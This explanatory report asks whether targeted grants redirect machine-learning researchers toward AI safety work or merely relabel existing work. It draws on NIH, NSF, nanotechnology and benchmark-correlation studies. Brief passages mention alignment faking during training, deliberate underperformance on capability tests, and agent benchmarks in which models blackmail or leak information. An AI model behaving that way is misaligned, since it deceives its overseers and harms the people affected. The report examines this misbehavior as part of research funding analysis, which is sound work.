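# Can targeted grant programs redirect mainstream machine learning researchers toward safety work?

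## How research grants work and what counts as AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, including unintended harm. Many people with the skills to do it work in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following hand-written rules, but most of them study other topics. Since 2015, governments, foundations and AI companies have offered grants to encourage them to work on safety. The intended recipients include established researchers, meaning people who lead a research group and built their publication record outside AI safety. It is hard to tell whether the grants change what these researchers study, because a professor who publishes on safety after accepting a grant may have planned to do so anyway.

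### How an academic group pays for its work

A grant usually supports a professor, several doctoral students, perhaps a postdoctoral researcher, and the computers they use. In the United States, the university pays most of the professor's salary. The National Science Foundation (NSF), a major government funder of academic computer science, treats research during the academic term as part of the job this salary covers. NSF's *Proposal Preparation Instructions* ordinarily let a senior researcher request no more than two months of salary a year across all NSF grants. A professor who wins no grants therefore keeps her job and most of her income.

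Her students depend more on grants. The Computing Research Association's *Graduate Support* gives 2025 figures for the US computing departments that answered its survey. External money paid for about 60% of the 9,207 research assistants, the doctoral students who earn their stipend by doing research, while universities paid for 99% of teaching assistants. A student whose professor has no grant may therefore have to teach, which leaves less time for research. The median research assistant in a US computer science department received about $27,400 for nine months. A grant pays more than that for each student, because it also covers employee benefits and "indirect costs", the university's charge for buildings and administration.

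Computing is the other large need of a machine learning group, and ordinary grants cover it unevenly. NSF lets applicants request specialized hardware if the project requires it and the group cannot reasonably get it elsewhere. It also pays for computer services if the university normally bills projects for them. In 2026 NSF announced regional hubs, run with state and local governments, to widen researchers' access to computing.

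According to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, the median US department with 26 to 50 tenure-track professors spent $10.8 million of external research money in the year. That is roughly $220,000 to $420,000 per professor, though the amount varies widely between groups. A grant of $200,000 a year would matter a great deal to a typical group leader, but it would rarely be her only source of funds.

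### Why a funder's influence is indirect

Azoulay and Li (2022), in *Scientific Grant Funding*, describe a grant as an upfront payment for research output that nobody can fully specify in advance or write into a contract. A grant-maker cannot ask for the money back if the project fails, whereas a contractor delivers what the buyer ordered and a prize sponsor pays only after somebody succeeds. Azoulay and Li argue that grants suit exploratory research, where the funder does not know what a solution would look like.

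The same openness gives the group leader a good deal of discretion. Under NSF's *Award Administration* (2024), she needs approval to change a project's objectives or scope, or to cut her own time on it by a quarter or more. She can change her methods, even substantially, just by notifying the agency, which says researchers "should feel free to pursue interesting and important leads". Her freedom depends on how broadly she wrote the objectives, and one like "make image classifiers more reliable" would cover almost anything. The conditions also apply only to that project, while other grants or university money fund the rest of the group's work.

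A funder in this position can decide which topics to offer money for, choose among the proposals it receives, and decide whether to renew a grant when it ends, but it cannot assign anyone a topic. Azoulay and Li point to renewal as a continuing source of influence, since most US life-science laboratories rely on renewing grants that last three to five years. But these choices influence only researchers who choose to apply, and a researcher who dislikes the topic on offer can look for another funder or run a smaller group for a while.

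The influence is probably even weaker where researchers depend less on competitive grants. In continental Europe, such grants played a minor role until the European Union founded the European Research Council in 2007. Some institutions, such as Germany's Max Planck institutes, still receive secure budgets that their directors divide up internally, so those directors have less reason to respond to a funder's call for proposals.

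### Open and targeted calls

Funders invite proposals mainly through open calls, in which researchers propose their own topics, and targeted calls, in which the funder chooses the topic and considers only proposals that fall within it. Much of the evidence on targeting comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research. NIH's *Types of Notices of Funding Opportunities (NOFOs)* calls its broad open calls "parent announcements" and its targeted calls "requests for applications", or RFAs. In an RFA, NIH names a well-defined scientific area and states how much money it has set aside, how many awards it expects to make and when applications are due. A panel convened for the purpose usually reviews the proposals, so they compete with one another and not with everything else NIH might fund. NIH also uses an intermediate type of call, the program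 announcement, to express interest in a topic, usually without reserving money for it.

Even a targeted call leaves the choice of project to the applicant. NIAID, the NIH institute for allergy and infectious diseases, tells researchers that they may propose what they like within the listed topics. It advises them to check whether their expertise matches the announcement and, if it doesn't quite fit, to bring in a collaborator who has it. It also warns that they may compete with world-class experts and must move quickly, because a request for applications (RFA) usually has a single deadline. These conditions might favor applicants who already work close to the topic, since they have the expertise and can write a credible proposal in time. But an applicant who fails in an RFA can resubmit the same project under an open call, which makes it less risky to prepare a proposal on an unfamiliar subject.

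For *The Elasticity of Science*, the economist Kyle Myers asked the NIH staff who manage RFAs why the agency targets particular topics. They repeatedly mentioned "portfolio gaps", areas of science in which the agency had no active grants. He also quotes Thomas Insel, who said as director of the National Institute of Mental Health that his institute used RFAs to support high-risk science that might fare badly in ordinary peer review, to create integrated programs that unsolicited proposals might never produce, and to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected". Congress also regularly requests research on particular topics in the bills that fund NIH, although staff tend to fold these requests into broader calls. After the 2016 Zika outbreak, for example, NIH sought a Zika vaccine through a call that covered many other pathogens too.

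The argument from neglect is the most relevant one for a young field, but a funder looking at an empty area cannot easily tell whether researchers lack money or there is little to discover. Azoulay and Li note that areas with little progress attract little funding, which in turn keeps progress slow. They suggest that opening such an area may take a long and deliberate effort, and give the example of genetics. In 1958 NIH set up a genetics review panel, whose members also organized symposia and published volumes on research standards. Applications in genetics grew about tenfold over the next twenty years, though some of that growth came from the rapid advance of genetics itself.

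There is also a case against targeting. Azoulay and Li argue that a funder should set the topic when it knows what it wants and can specify it, as a defense agency often can. Otherwise it should let researchers propose topics, because they collectively know more than administrators about where progress is likely. NIH has recently moved in this direction, cutting its active funding opportunities from more than 800 at the start of 2025 to fewer than 500 at the end (Lorsch, 2026, *NIH's Path to a Simpler Funding Opportunity Landscape*). Lorsch, who oversees NIH's external grants, argues that narrow calls lead researchers to tailor their ideas to the announcement, that they may put early-career scientists and poorer institutions at a disadvantage, and that some attracted few applications or none. NIH still keeps targeted calls for specific gaps and urgent needs. NSF is consolidating its calls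 too, as Stone told researchers in September (2026, *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*). However, in November the agency backed away from a plan to align its grantmaking process with a White House budget office proposal (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*).

### What AI safety research covers

There is no generally agreed definition of AI safety. Some people use the term for any work that reduces harm from AI, including accidents, misuse and unfair decisions. Others use it only for work on the danger that highly capable systems will escape human control. *A Call for AI Safety Research*, a targeted 2025 grant call from the US philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), leans toward the narrower meaning. It focuses mainly on misalignment, the possibility that AI systems "might pursue goals that no one gave them"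 and harm people in the process. It lists 21 research areas, most of them about large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots.

Several of these areas involve adversarial testing, in which one team tries to make a model keep to its rules and another looks for inputs that make it break them. Others concern misbehavior that might appear only in more capable models, such as pretending to share the developers' aims during training or deliberately performing badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Another group deals with transparency, where researchers study a neural network's internal computations so they can predict or change what it does. The list also includes theory, such as estimating the probability of a failure too rare to show up in testing, and conceptual work on the risks themselves. Open Philanthropy acknowledges that the selection is biased toward areas its own evaluators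 know, and that the categories overlap.

Some AI safety research has few uses outside safety. For example, hardly anyone would study whether models fake their aims during training if they weren't concerned about safety. Much of the rest has a long history in mainstream machine learning, which makes it hard to say whether it counts as safety research.

Researchers can use identical methods, and sometimes identical code, for safety and for other purposes. Adversarial robustness is the study of how models behave when someone alters their inputs to fool them. A researcher might work on it to protect a spam filter, to understand why a network misreads a picture that looks unchanged to a person, or to stop a future AI agent from being manipulated into doing something dangerous. Interpretability, the attempt to understand how a model arrives at its outputs, can help an engineer find a bug or a bank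 explain why it refused a loan. It might also reveal that a model is deceiving its users. Uncertainty estimation aims to make a model indicate how likely it is to be wrong. Hospitals want this so that software can refer doubtful scans to a doctor, and a safety researcher may want it so that an autonomous system stops and asks before acting in an unfamiliar situation.

A researcher's motive affects which systems she tests and which failures she counts, even though a good method works regardless of why it was invented. Much academic work on robustness, for example, assumes an attacker who can change each pixel of an image only slightly, whereas someone attacking a language model can type anything. Defenses against small pixel changes may do little to protect a language model. Two proposals with the same keyword can therefore differ considerably in their value to a safety funder.

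Funders ask applicants to explain how their work relates to safety. Open Philanthropy, for example, tells applicants that it may ask them to connect a proposal to the risks that motivate its call for proposals. The request is reasonable, but a capable researcher could probably write a convincing explanation for work she began two years before the call.

### Three possible answers

Suppose a professor who has spent ten years studying the robustness of image classifiers wins a grant targeted at AI safety. Over the next three years, her group publishes several papers on attacks against language models. There are three quite different explanations for the move to language models.

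One possibility is redirection, in which she would have kept working on images without the program but changed her mind because of the grant or the prospect of getting it. Another is relabeling, in which her group had already planned the language-model papers and she described them in the funder's terms without changing the work. The third is selection, in which she had already begun to move toward safety for her own reasons and applied because the call suited her. A single grant can involve more than one of these. For example, a researcher already moving toward safety might relabel one project and start another that she would not otherwise have attempted.

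Her list of publications would look much the same in every case. The explanations differ in what she would have done without the program, which nobody observes directly. Researchers have devised tests for relabeling to try to get around this problem, which also limits what we can learn from counting people who switch. Open Philanthropy reports having seen many researchers move into safety and produce impactful work. That may well be true, but it does not show how many of them needed a grant to do it.

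For a funder, the difference is partly one of cost. Economists use the term additionality for the part of the funded work that would not have happened without the grant. If a program funds 20 projects at $500,000 each, and none would have gone ahead otherwise, each additional project cost $500,000. If 15 would have gone ahead anyway, the program spent $10 million to get five additional projects, or $2 million each. The money for the other 15 may still let a group hire another student or finish sooner. It may also free other funds, but the researcher, not the funder, decides how to spend them.

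The best decision for a funder also depends on which explanation is right. If grants redirect people, a larger program could bring more researchers into the field. If relabeling is common, a larger program would mostly attract better-written applications, and the funder would do better to examine more closely what is new in each proposal. Selection is the least clear case, because a researcher already moving into AI safety may still lack students or computing, and a grant could get her there faster. That would matter a lot to a funder who thinks time is short, but less to one who wants to bring in people who would otherwise have stayed away.

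## Changing direction versus relabeling existing work

To tell redirection from relabeling, an evaluator has to compare the work a group did during a grant program with the work it would have done in those years without the program. The program redirected the group if the topics differ, whereas the group relabeled its work if only the description in its proposal or papers differs. Selection complicates any comparison with other groups, because groups that apply would probably have done more safety work than the rest even without the program.

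Additionality overlaps with redirection but can occur without it. A group that already studies safety might use a grant to hire a student and write one more safety paper, which is additional even though nobody has changed direction. A program can also redirect a researcher without funding her work, if she prepares a proposal on a new topic, loses the competition and pursues the topic anyway.

### An invented case

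Suppose a group that studies the robustness of image classifiers publishes one paper a year that it labels as safety research. It wins a grant from a targeted call on AI safety, and the number rises to four. The group had planned two of the three extra papers before the call appeared, one on stickers that make a classifier misread road signs and the other on detecting images unlike any in the training data. It would have published both without mentioning AI safety, and it only rewrote their introductions. The third paper is new work on attacks that make language models ignore their rules. Over the same period, similar groups without a grant also added one new safety paper each, because language models were becoming more important throughout the field.

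| What the evaluator counts | Change in the funded group | Change in similar unfunded groups | Apparent effect of the grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers labeled as safety | +3 | +1 | 2 |
| Papers that are new safety work | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The group labeled three more papers as safety work, but only one reflected a change in its research, and the grant did not cause that change. To find this out, an evaluator has to read the papers and compare the group with unfunded groups. If she makes the comparison but counts only labels, she credits the grant with two papers, both of them relabeled. If she reads the papers but has no comparison group, she credits the grant with one paper that the group would probably have written anyway.

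The result depends heavily on how similar the comparison groups are. Robustness groups in general might have added no safety papers, so comparing this group with them would make it look as though the grant caused its new safety paper. But this group may have applied because one of its students had already started experimenting with language models. The difference would then come from selection, and the evaluator would need to find unfunded groups with a similar student.

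The reason the unfunded groups changed also matters. If they had entered the same competition and become interested in safety while writing their proposals, receiving a grant would still have had no effect on the number of papers, but the program might have redirected everyone who applied.

An evaluator rarely knows what a group had planned. Older proposals, students' thesis plans and early drafts might contain some evidence, but most of these are private. The researchers know more, and some have discussed their plans in interviews.

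### How scientists fit proposals to funders

In *Maneuvering through a Changing Funding Terrain*, Kladakis, Aagaard and Hansen (2022) interviewed ten biomedical scientists at the University of Copenhagen to learn how scientists adapt to what funders want. Five worked in an ordinary department that relied on university money and small grants. The other five worked in two well-equipped research centers funded mainly by ten-year grants from a private foundation linked to a large drug company.

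Scientists in both places said they had to frame their research to suit funders more than they used to. One in the department said you probably have to "twist things a bit more" to win a grant. Another, at a center, described working out how to phrase ideas to best suit each foundation. This is relabeling, or at least the start of it, and the scientists seem to have regarded it as a normal part of applying.

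Some of them had also changed what they studied. A department scientist who used to stay with one topic now switched between several to improve the odds of getting funding. A center scientist, at first driven by curiosity, was turning toward cancer-related drugs that would be easy to sell, and called such work "grant worthy". Four of the five department scientists said they couldn't do the research they ideally wanted to do, while all the center scientists said they largely could.

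One center scientist described a case between changing direction and relabeling. A group may have preliminary data for ten projects. When a call for proposals appears, the group picks the projects whose topics have the best chance of funding, even if the scientist would rather work on one that is too basic for the funder. This is a modest form of redirection. The call affects which project goes ahead, but all ten ideas came from the group's existing work, and if the group would have done the chosen project a year later anyway, the call changed only the order.

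The interviews show that scientists both change direction and relabel existing work, but not how often they do either. Ten people at one university is a small sample, and Kladakis and colleagues chose Copenhagen as an extreme case because private money plays an unusually large part in Danish medical research. They also say they did not try to establish a causal link between funding and research practice. Scientists describing their own motives may understate their relabeling, or blame funders for changes they would have made anyway.

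Interviews in another field suggest that how researchers respond to grants depends on their circumstances. Laudel (2006), in *The art of getting funded*, compared experimental physicists at German and Australian universities, who had come to depend on outside grants as university budgets shrank. Their strategies for choosing funders and adapting their research differed between the two countries, where funding conditions differed, and between top scientists and the rest. The same call for proposals could therefore lead one group to relabel its work and another to change it. In a later survey of such strategies, *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, Laudel (2023) separates ways of acquiring money from changes to the content of research, but argues that even the ways of acquiring money affect the research.

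Gläser and Laudel (2016), in *Governing Science*, reviewed what sociologists and policy researchers had learned about how funding shapes the content of research. They concluded that window dressing is important in winning grants, but that funders' priorities also influence topics. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because few studies have examined changes in topic, and those that have rely mostly on researchers' own reports.

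Their review also suggests why an established researcher might prefer relabeling. Grant reviewers favor proposals that build on an applicant's earlier work, which makes it difficult to win a grant for something quite new. If she describes her existing work in the funder's terms, reviewers will see a strong record behind it. To try a new topic, she may have to "bootleg" it, which means starting it quietly with money from a grant for something else. Bootlegging is the reverse of relabeling, because it changes the work but not the official description. A count of safety grants or safety-labeled projects can therefore miss some real changes of direction as well as include false ones.

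Whether researchers change direction or relabel existing work may also depend on how much spare money they have. Gläser and Laudel describe a 1996 study by Leydesdorff and Gauthier of how Dutch and Canadian scientists responded to national programs for priority topics. The Dutch scientists used the programs to expand research in the chosen areas, while the Canadians seem to have used them to fund work they were already doing. Leydesdorff and Gauthier attributed this partly to "organizational slack", such as lump-sum university funding. Dutch groups could add research on the government's priorities because other money covered their existing work, but Canadian groups needed the new money to keep that work going. If this explanation is right, the researchers most tempted to relabel are those who are short of money, and a grant also matters most to them.

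### Nanotechnology after 2000

Nanotechnology is a good place to look for large-scale relabeling. In 2000 the US government announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a program to coordinate and expand federal funding for research on very small structures. Eric Drexler and others had already used the word "nanotechnology" for machines built atom by atom, which might one day travel through the bloodstream and destroy tumors, but many of the scientists who adopted the label were doing more familiar kinds of research.

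Mark Ratner, who wrote a popular introduction to the subject, complained about this within three years. According to *"Nano" a Gigantic Label* (2003), a short article on Military.com, he said scientists were doing small-scale chemistry, biology and materials science under the name "nano" and "dressing (their research) up". This is one expert's opinion, and it depends on what the word ought to mean. A chemist who had spent years making particles a few nanometers wide could accurately relabel her work "nano", even if she changed nothing except the title of her next proposal. The same could be true of a robustness researcher who starts to call her work AI safety.

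Counting papers does not separate new research from relabeled work. Using what they call a broad definition, Shapira and Wang identified more than 91,500 nanotechnology articles published worldwide between August 2008 and July 2009. That total includes new research, old research with a new name, and research that would have grown without any initiative. Nobody seems to have worked out how large each part was.

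Gläser and Laudel cite Bernadette Bensaude-Vincent's work on nanotechnology, materials science and synthetic biology, which found that researchers in these supposedly new fields "still remain strongly grounded in their referent disciplines", the ones they came from. They also discuss Arie Rip's idea of umbrella terms, whose unclear scope helps scientists raise money for work that they can't yet describe precisely. Such a term can also suggest a joint effort where none exists. Gläser and Laudel still have little doubt that targeted funding for emerging fields increased research on the intended topics as well as window dressing, but they say that far less is known about how the research changed in detail.

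In stem cell research, by contrast, the government's category depended on something officials could check. In 2001 the Bush administration allowed federal money for research on existing lines of human embryonic stem cells but not on new ones. A laboratory couldn't make work on a new line eligible by describing it differently. Gläser and Laudel cite Furman and colleagues' finding that US research with these cells declined until 2003, then recovered between 2004 and 2007 thanks to international collaboration and elite universities with easy access to other money. The policy restricted funding rather than offering it, so it is only loosely comparable to a targeted call. But it fits the idea that relabeling is easiest when a category has vague boundaries, as nanotechnology and AI safety do.

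### Medical grants that produce papers on other subjects

A funder might try to detect relabeling by checking whether a grant's papers match its stated topic. *Unexpectedness in medical research* (Aslan, Yaqub and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison for about 91,000 NIH grants that began between 2008 and 2016. NIH assigns each grant to one or more categories, such as a disease or a type of research, but it does not categorize the resulting papers, so Aslan and colleagues trained a program on the grants' abstracts to sort the papers into the same categories. This let them compare categories across more than 1.2 million pairs of a grant and a resulting paper.

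In 70% of the pairs, the paper had at least one category that the grant lacked. On average, 40% of a paper's categories were new. Some of this difference came from categories that mean almost the same thing, such as "tobacco" and "tobacco smoke and health". When Aslan and colleagues merged similar categories into 32 clusters, the share of papers with at least one new cluster fell to 58%. The program also made some false matches, but a simulation that allowed for them lowered the original 70% only to 66%.

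Medical research is probably easier to steer than these figures suggest. Most papers have several categories, and a paper on diabetes that also covers kidney disease is still about diabetes. The paper and its grant had no category in common in only 13% of the pairs. Aslan and colleagues therefore see support for both sides of an old argument between those who think science is too unpredictable to plan and those who want NIH to direct more money at particular diseases.

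Papers from grants awarded through targeted calls (RFAs) were roughly three to four percentage points more likely to include an unexpected category than papers from other grants, after adjusting for the grant's size, its number of categories and several other features. Some applicants may have stretched their proposals to fit the call and then returned to their own interests. But RFAs may also fund subjects that touch on more areas of medicine, and the study is descriptive, so it can't show which explanation is correct.

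A more basic problem with using this method to detect relabeling is that a researcher who describes existing work in the funder's terms will publish papers that closely match her proposal. In the invented case, all four of the group's papers would count as on target, although the grant caused none of them. A researcher trying something new might depart from her plan as she learned more about the subject, and she would look less reliable. Additionality depends on what a group would have done without the grant, which this test doesn't measure. A closer measure is how much the text of a researcher's papers changes after a grant, compared with the papers of similar researchers over the same period.

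### Safety benchmarks that track general capability

A machine learning paper may count as safety research because it reports a better score on a safety benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks for testing models. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined whether such scores measure anything distinct from a model's general capability. If they don't, a company can report progress on safety by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in capability as advances in safety. Their question resembles the additionality question because it concerns whether a safety score would have risen anyway as models improved.

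They first gave each model a single capability score. They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks, which covered subjects such as mathematics, common sense and medicine, and put them all on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results along which the models differed most, and used each model's position along it as its capability score. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so models that did well on one test generally did well on the others.

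Ren and colleagues next ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, zero means no tendency either way, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to score worse on safety. As a rough guide to what counts as high, the ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. For image models, they measured capability by accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures.

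| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Whether a model's answers suit human preferences | 78.7% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| ImageNet-A | Classifying naturally difficult images | 97.9% |
| PGD on ImageNet | Resisting small, deliberate changes to an image | −41.8% |
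| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat a model's rules | −31.4% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. The robustness results are especially relevant to the hypothetical group. Researchers use the word "robustness" both for performance on ImageNet-A, where better image classifiers nearly always score higher, and for resistance to deliberately altered images, where better classifiers did not. Two papers could therefore carry the same safety label even though one reports an improvement that ordinary progress would have brought anyway.

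The choice of formula can determine how strongly a calibration measure tracks accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% confident. One common measure of this is the Brier score, for which lower is better. If c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right at that level of confidence, the score is the average of (p − c)² + p(1 − p). The first term is the calibration error, and the second shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. A model that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time therefore scores 0.0475, while one that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time scores 0.24, even though both are perfectly calibrated. Across language models, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between the Brier score and accuracy, but only 20.1% between calibration error alone and accuracy.

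Ren and colleagues suggest three sources of safetywashing: public relations, the habit of treating anything by a well-known safety researcher as safety research, and grant applications in which researchers describe capability work as safety to please a funder. The last is plausible, but they did not study grant applications. Their data cover only benchmarks, so "around half" is not an estimate of how much AI safety research is relabeled. They also left out areas without established benchmarks, including transparency.

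A paper can still contribute to safety when the benchmark it uses correlates highly with general capabilities. A researcher can apply a new method to one model and raise its TruthfulQA score without making it more capable. Comparing models of different sizes wouldn't show whether her method worked. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often hold the model fixed to get around the correlation, but they consider this a weak safeguard. Early research on corrupted images, for example, used measures that adjusted for general performance, but later researchers gradually stopped using them.

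Later studies support the warning but make it harder to fix a list of benchmarks that track capability. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 on safety benchmarks for AI agents, systems that use tools and carry out multi-step tasks. In one benchmark, R-Judge, a model must decide whether a record of an agent's actions is unsafe. Its correlation with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 0.71 when scored by average accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when scored only by how often a model recognized safe records as safe. The second correlation was 0.85 for the first nine models they tried, so a small sample could have led them to the opposite conclusion.

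Wang and colleagues also tested models in fictional situations where they could blackmail someone or leak information. Among 21 models, the more capable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. Among 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, although chance could account for the difference. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 agent benchmarks, several of which also suggest that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own. In others, agents recognized that an action was unsafe and did it anyway. This fits Ren and colleagues' tentative distinction between tests of what a model knows about right and wrong, where scores improve with capability, and tests of what it tends to do, where they may not. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek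 scored slightly below a related model without reasoning, 0.48 against 0.52, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

How a benchmark scores answers can matter as much as its subject. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took 13 models' answers to the questions in five benchmarks, all of which draw on AI companies' usage policies, and scored each answer with all five benchmarks' methods. One benchmark's method rated 97% of the answers to its own questions unsafe, while another benchmark's method rated about 12% of those same answers unsafe. Rankings were stable for the safest and least safe models but not in the middle, where one model fine-tuned for finance ranged across nine places. A researcher can therefore choose, perhaps without meaning to, a benchmark that makes her work look like a larger contribution to safety than another benchmark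 would.

### Whether relabeled work is still worth funding

Relabeled work can be useful. If the two planned papers in the invented case help protect future AI systems, they do so regardless of who funded them or how they are introduced. The new label may help a little, because a safety researcher looking for work on unfamiliar inputs is more likely to find a paper that mentions safety. But unless the grant made the papers better or got them out sooner, these benefits don't justify it, because the group would have written both papers anyway.

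A more interesting defense of relabeling is that it might later lead a group to take up new work and change direction. A professor who has told a funder that her group works on safety will have to report on that work. Students who care about the subject may apply to join her, and editors may ask her to review papers about it. Gläser and Laudel describe a similar process, which Rip called a promise-requirement cycle. Scientists make promises to get money, and the promises turn into expectations that their field has to meet.

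Nanotechnology provides some support for this argument, because government interest helped new fields form and grow quickly, and the growth was probably not all in name. On the other hand, Bensaude-Vincent's findings suggest that scientists can work under a shared label without leaving their original disciplines. A label that becomes too broad also does harm. When "AI safety" covers most of machine learning, a student or a funder learns less from seeing it on a paper, and money can go to projects that are safety research only in name, as Open Philanthropy feared in 2017. The harm is greater if the relabeled project makes AI systems more capable without making them safer, because the funder may then be paying to speed up the development it worries about.

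A relabeled grant may also do some good if the professor spends the money it frees on a safety project too speculative to win its own grant. An evaluator could look for such effects by following the funded group and similar unfunded groups for several more years. If the label or the freed money drew the funded group further into safety, that group should eventually produce more new safety work than the others, even though they all produced about the same amount at first.

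## What it costs to move a researcher to a new topic

A group leader who takes up a new topic has to learn another literature, may need different equipment and collaborators, and will probably publish less for a while, in a field where few people know her. Relabeling an existing project only requires rewriting its introduction. Economists call the burdens of changing topics switching costs. A modest grant could attract researchers from fairly distant topics if these costs are low, but if they are high, it would mainly attract people whose work was already close.

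Myers estimated the cost of moving scientists to new topics in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) by looking at which scientists applied to targeted calls from NIH. "Elasticity" here means how much scientists change what they study when the money on offer changes.

### Inferring a price from who applies

The targeted calls that Myers studied usually set aside $2 million to $3 million for a fairly narrow subject. *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, his October 2019 article for general readers, gives brain tumors in children and therapy for opioid abuse as examples. Each call was close to some scientists' earlier work and far from others'. If scientists tend to ignore calls far from their work unless the budget is large, the extra money gives some idea of what moving to the new topic costs them.

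Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists apply at the same rate to a $2 million call near their own subject and a $5 million call further away. The simplest interpretation is that the extra $3 million roughly offsets the extra distance. Myers applied this reasoning to about 140,000 scientists who might have responded to NIH's calls. He recorded whether each scientist had applied to each call. Of the 20.2 million scientist-call pairs, about one in 1,800 resulted in an application.

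To measure topic similarity, Myers used an algorithm that Lin and Wilbur had developed for finding related articles in PubMed, the main database of biomedical papers. For two documents *a* and *b*, the score is

Sim(a, b) = Σ w(j, a) × w(j, b),

where the sum runs over every topic *j*, and w(j, a) is the weight of topic *j* in document *a*. The weight is larger if the document mentions the topic often and if the topic is rare elsewhere. Two papers that keep returning to the same uncommon virus therefore score higher than two that both discuss cells. Myers scored each call's objectives against each scientist's earlier papers. In some versions he used her closest paper from the previous five years, and in others the average or median over everything she had published.

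The distance between a scientist's past work and a call for proposals usually differs from the distance she would have to move to apply, because she can propose whichever part of the topic is closest to her own work. Myers could measure the second distance only for applicants, by comparing their proposals with their earlier papers. He found a regular relationship between the two distances for this group and used it to predict how far everyone else would have had to move.

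He also had to allow for competition. A call with a large budget attracts more applicants, so a scientist who likes the money may still stay away because she expects a crowd. Myers first predicted every scientist's chance of applying from her similarity to the call and the size of the budget. For each scientist, he then added up the predictions for everyone else to estimate how many rivals she would expect, and included that number in a second calculation:

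chance of applying = α + σS + φB + δN + other factors

Here S is the scientist's similarity to the call, B is the budget and N is the expected number of rivals. The other factors include the year and the NIH institute that issued the call. If S falls by one unit, the chance of applying falls by σ, and the budget has to rise by σ/φ to restore it. The price is based on that ratio. Without N, the estimated effect of the budget was a little over half as large, so leaving out competition makes scientists look less interested in money than they are.

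### How large the price is

Both similarity and money made scientists more likely to apply, but similarity mattered much more. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a short summary of the published paper, reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. In most of Myers's calculations, an increase of one standard deviation in similarity raised the chance of applying three to six times as much as an increase of one standard deviation in the budget. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely a quantity usually varies.)

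Myers has expressed the price in several ways since he first circulated the paper as a draft in 2018.

| Version | Change in direction | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Myers, 2018 draft | One standard deviation | A fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year |
| Myers, 2019 article | 30% | Roughly $4 million in expected funds |
| Myers, appendix to the 2020 paper | One standard deviation | A fourfold increase in expected funds |
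| Myers, 2024 lecture | A small percentage change | About 10% more funding for each 1% |

The last row comes from Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), which put the elasticity at about 0.1. The dollar figures may be versions of the same estimate, since an extra $1 million a year for four years is $4 million. The published abstract gives no dollar figure, only the statement that even a small change of direction requires "a substantial amount of funding in expectation".

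One standard deviation is a small move. In the appendix, Myers illustrates it with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A typical next project for an NIH applicant would be about as similar to that work as testing a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus (SIV), a relative of HIV, in the same species. Testing a dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys would be one standard deviation closer. Myers estimates that the virologist would need a fourfold increase in expected funding to be as willing to take on the SIV project as the dengue project.

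Changes of 30% were common in the data, according to the 2019 article, even though the estimated price of $4 million is far more than NIH awards through any of its usual types of grant. In one of Myers's samples, the average award was worth about $1.9 million over its full term. Some scientists therefore moved that far for much less than the estimated price, perhaps because they wanted to change direction anyway. The selection problem applies here too, because the estimate is for a scientist who is otherwise indifferent, and the people who actually apply may need much less persuading.

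### What else the price might include

Myers observed who applied but not why others didn't, so the $4 million could include several things besides the cost of changing topic. It is also research funding rather than personal income, so a scientist who passes up the chance of a $4 million grant doesn't lose $4 million of her own, and a funder that pays it gets research in return.

Some of the money it takes to move a researcher probably compensates for the effort of applying. Myers assumes in his basic theory that applying to a targeted competition takes as much effort as applying to an open one, apart from the cost of switching topics. But if NIH's single deadlines make targeted proposals harder for everybody to write, a comparison between the two kinds of competition would count that extra work as a cost of switching. His main calculation largely avoids this problem by comparing targeted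 calls with one another, since they all require similar paperwork. It still includes the effort that grows with the distance between a researcher's current topic and the new one. A newcomer may need months to read the literature and find a collaborator before she can write a credible proposal, and she loses that time even if she doesn't win the grant.

A scientist whose work is far from the topic has more to learn and may also expect a lower chance of winning, because reviewers tend to favor applicants with a record on the topic. Myers's estimate combines the effects of similarity on the expected reward and on the cost of entering, so part of the $4 million could be compensation for poor odds. A funder that judged newcomers separately might attract them with less money, even though the new topic would be just as hard to learn.

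Researchers' dislike of risk could also raise the price. Myers treats the value of applying as the expected award minus the cost, so a one-in-four chance of $2 million counts as $500,000. But a professor with students to pay may much prefer a guaranteed $500,000. The $4 million is also an expected amount, and a cautious researcher might accept a smaller sum if the funder guaranteed it.

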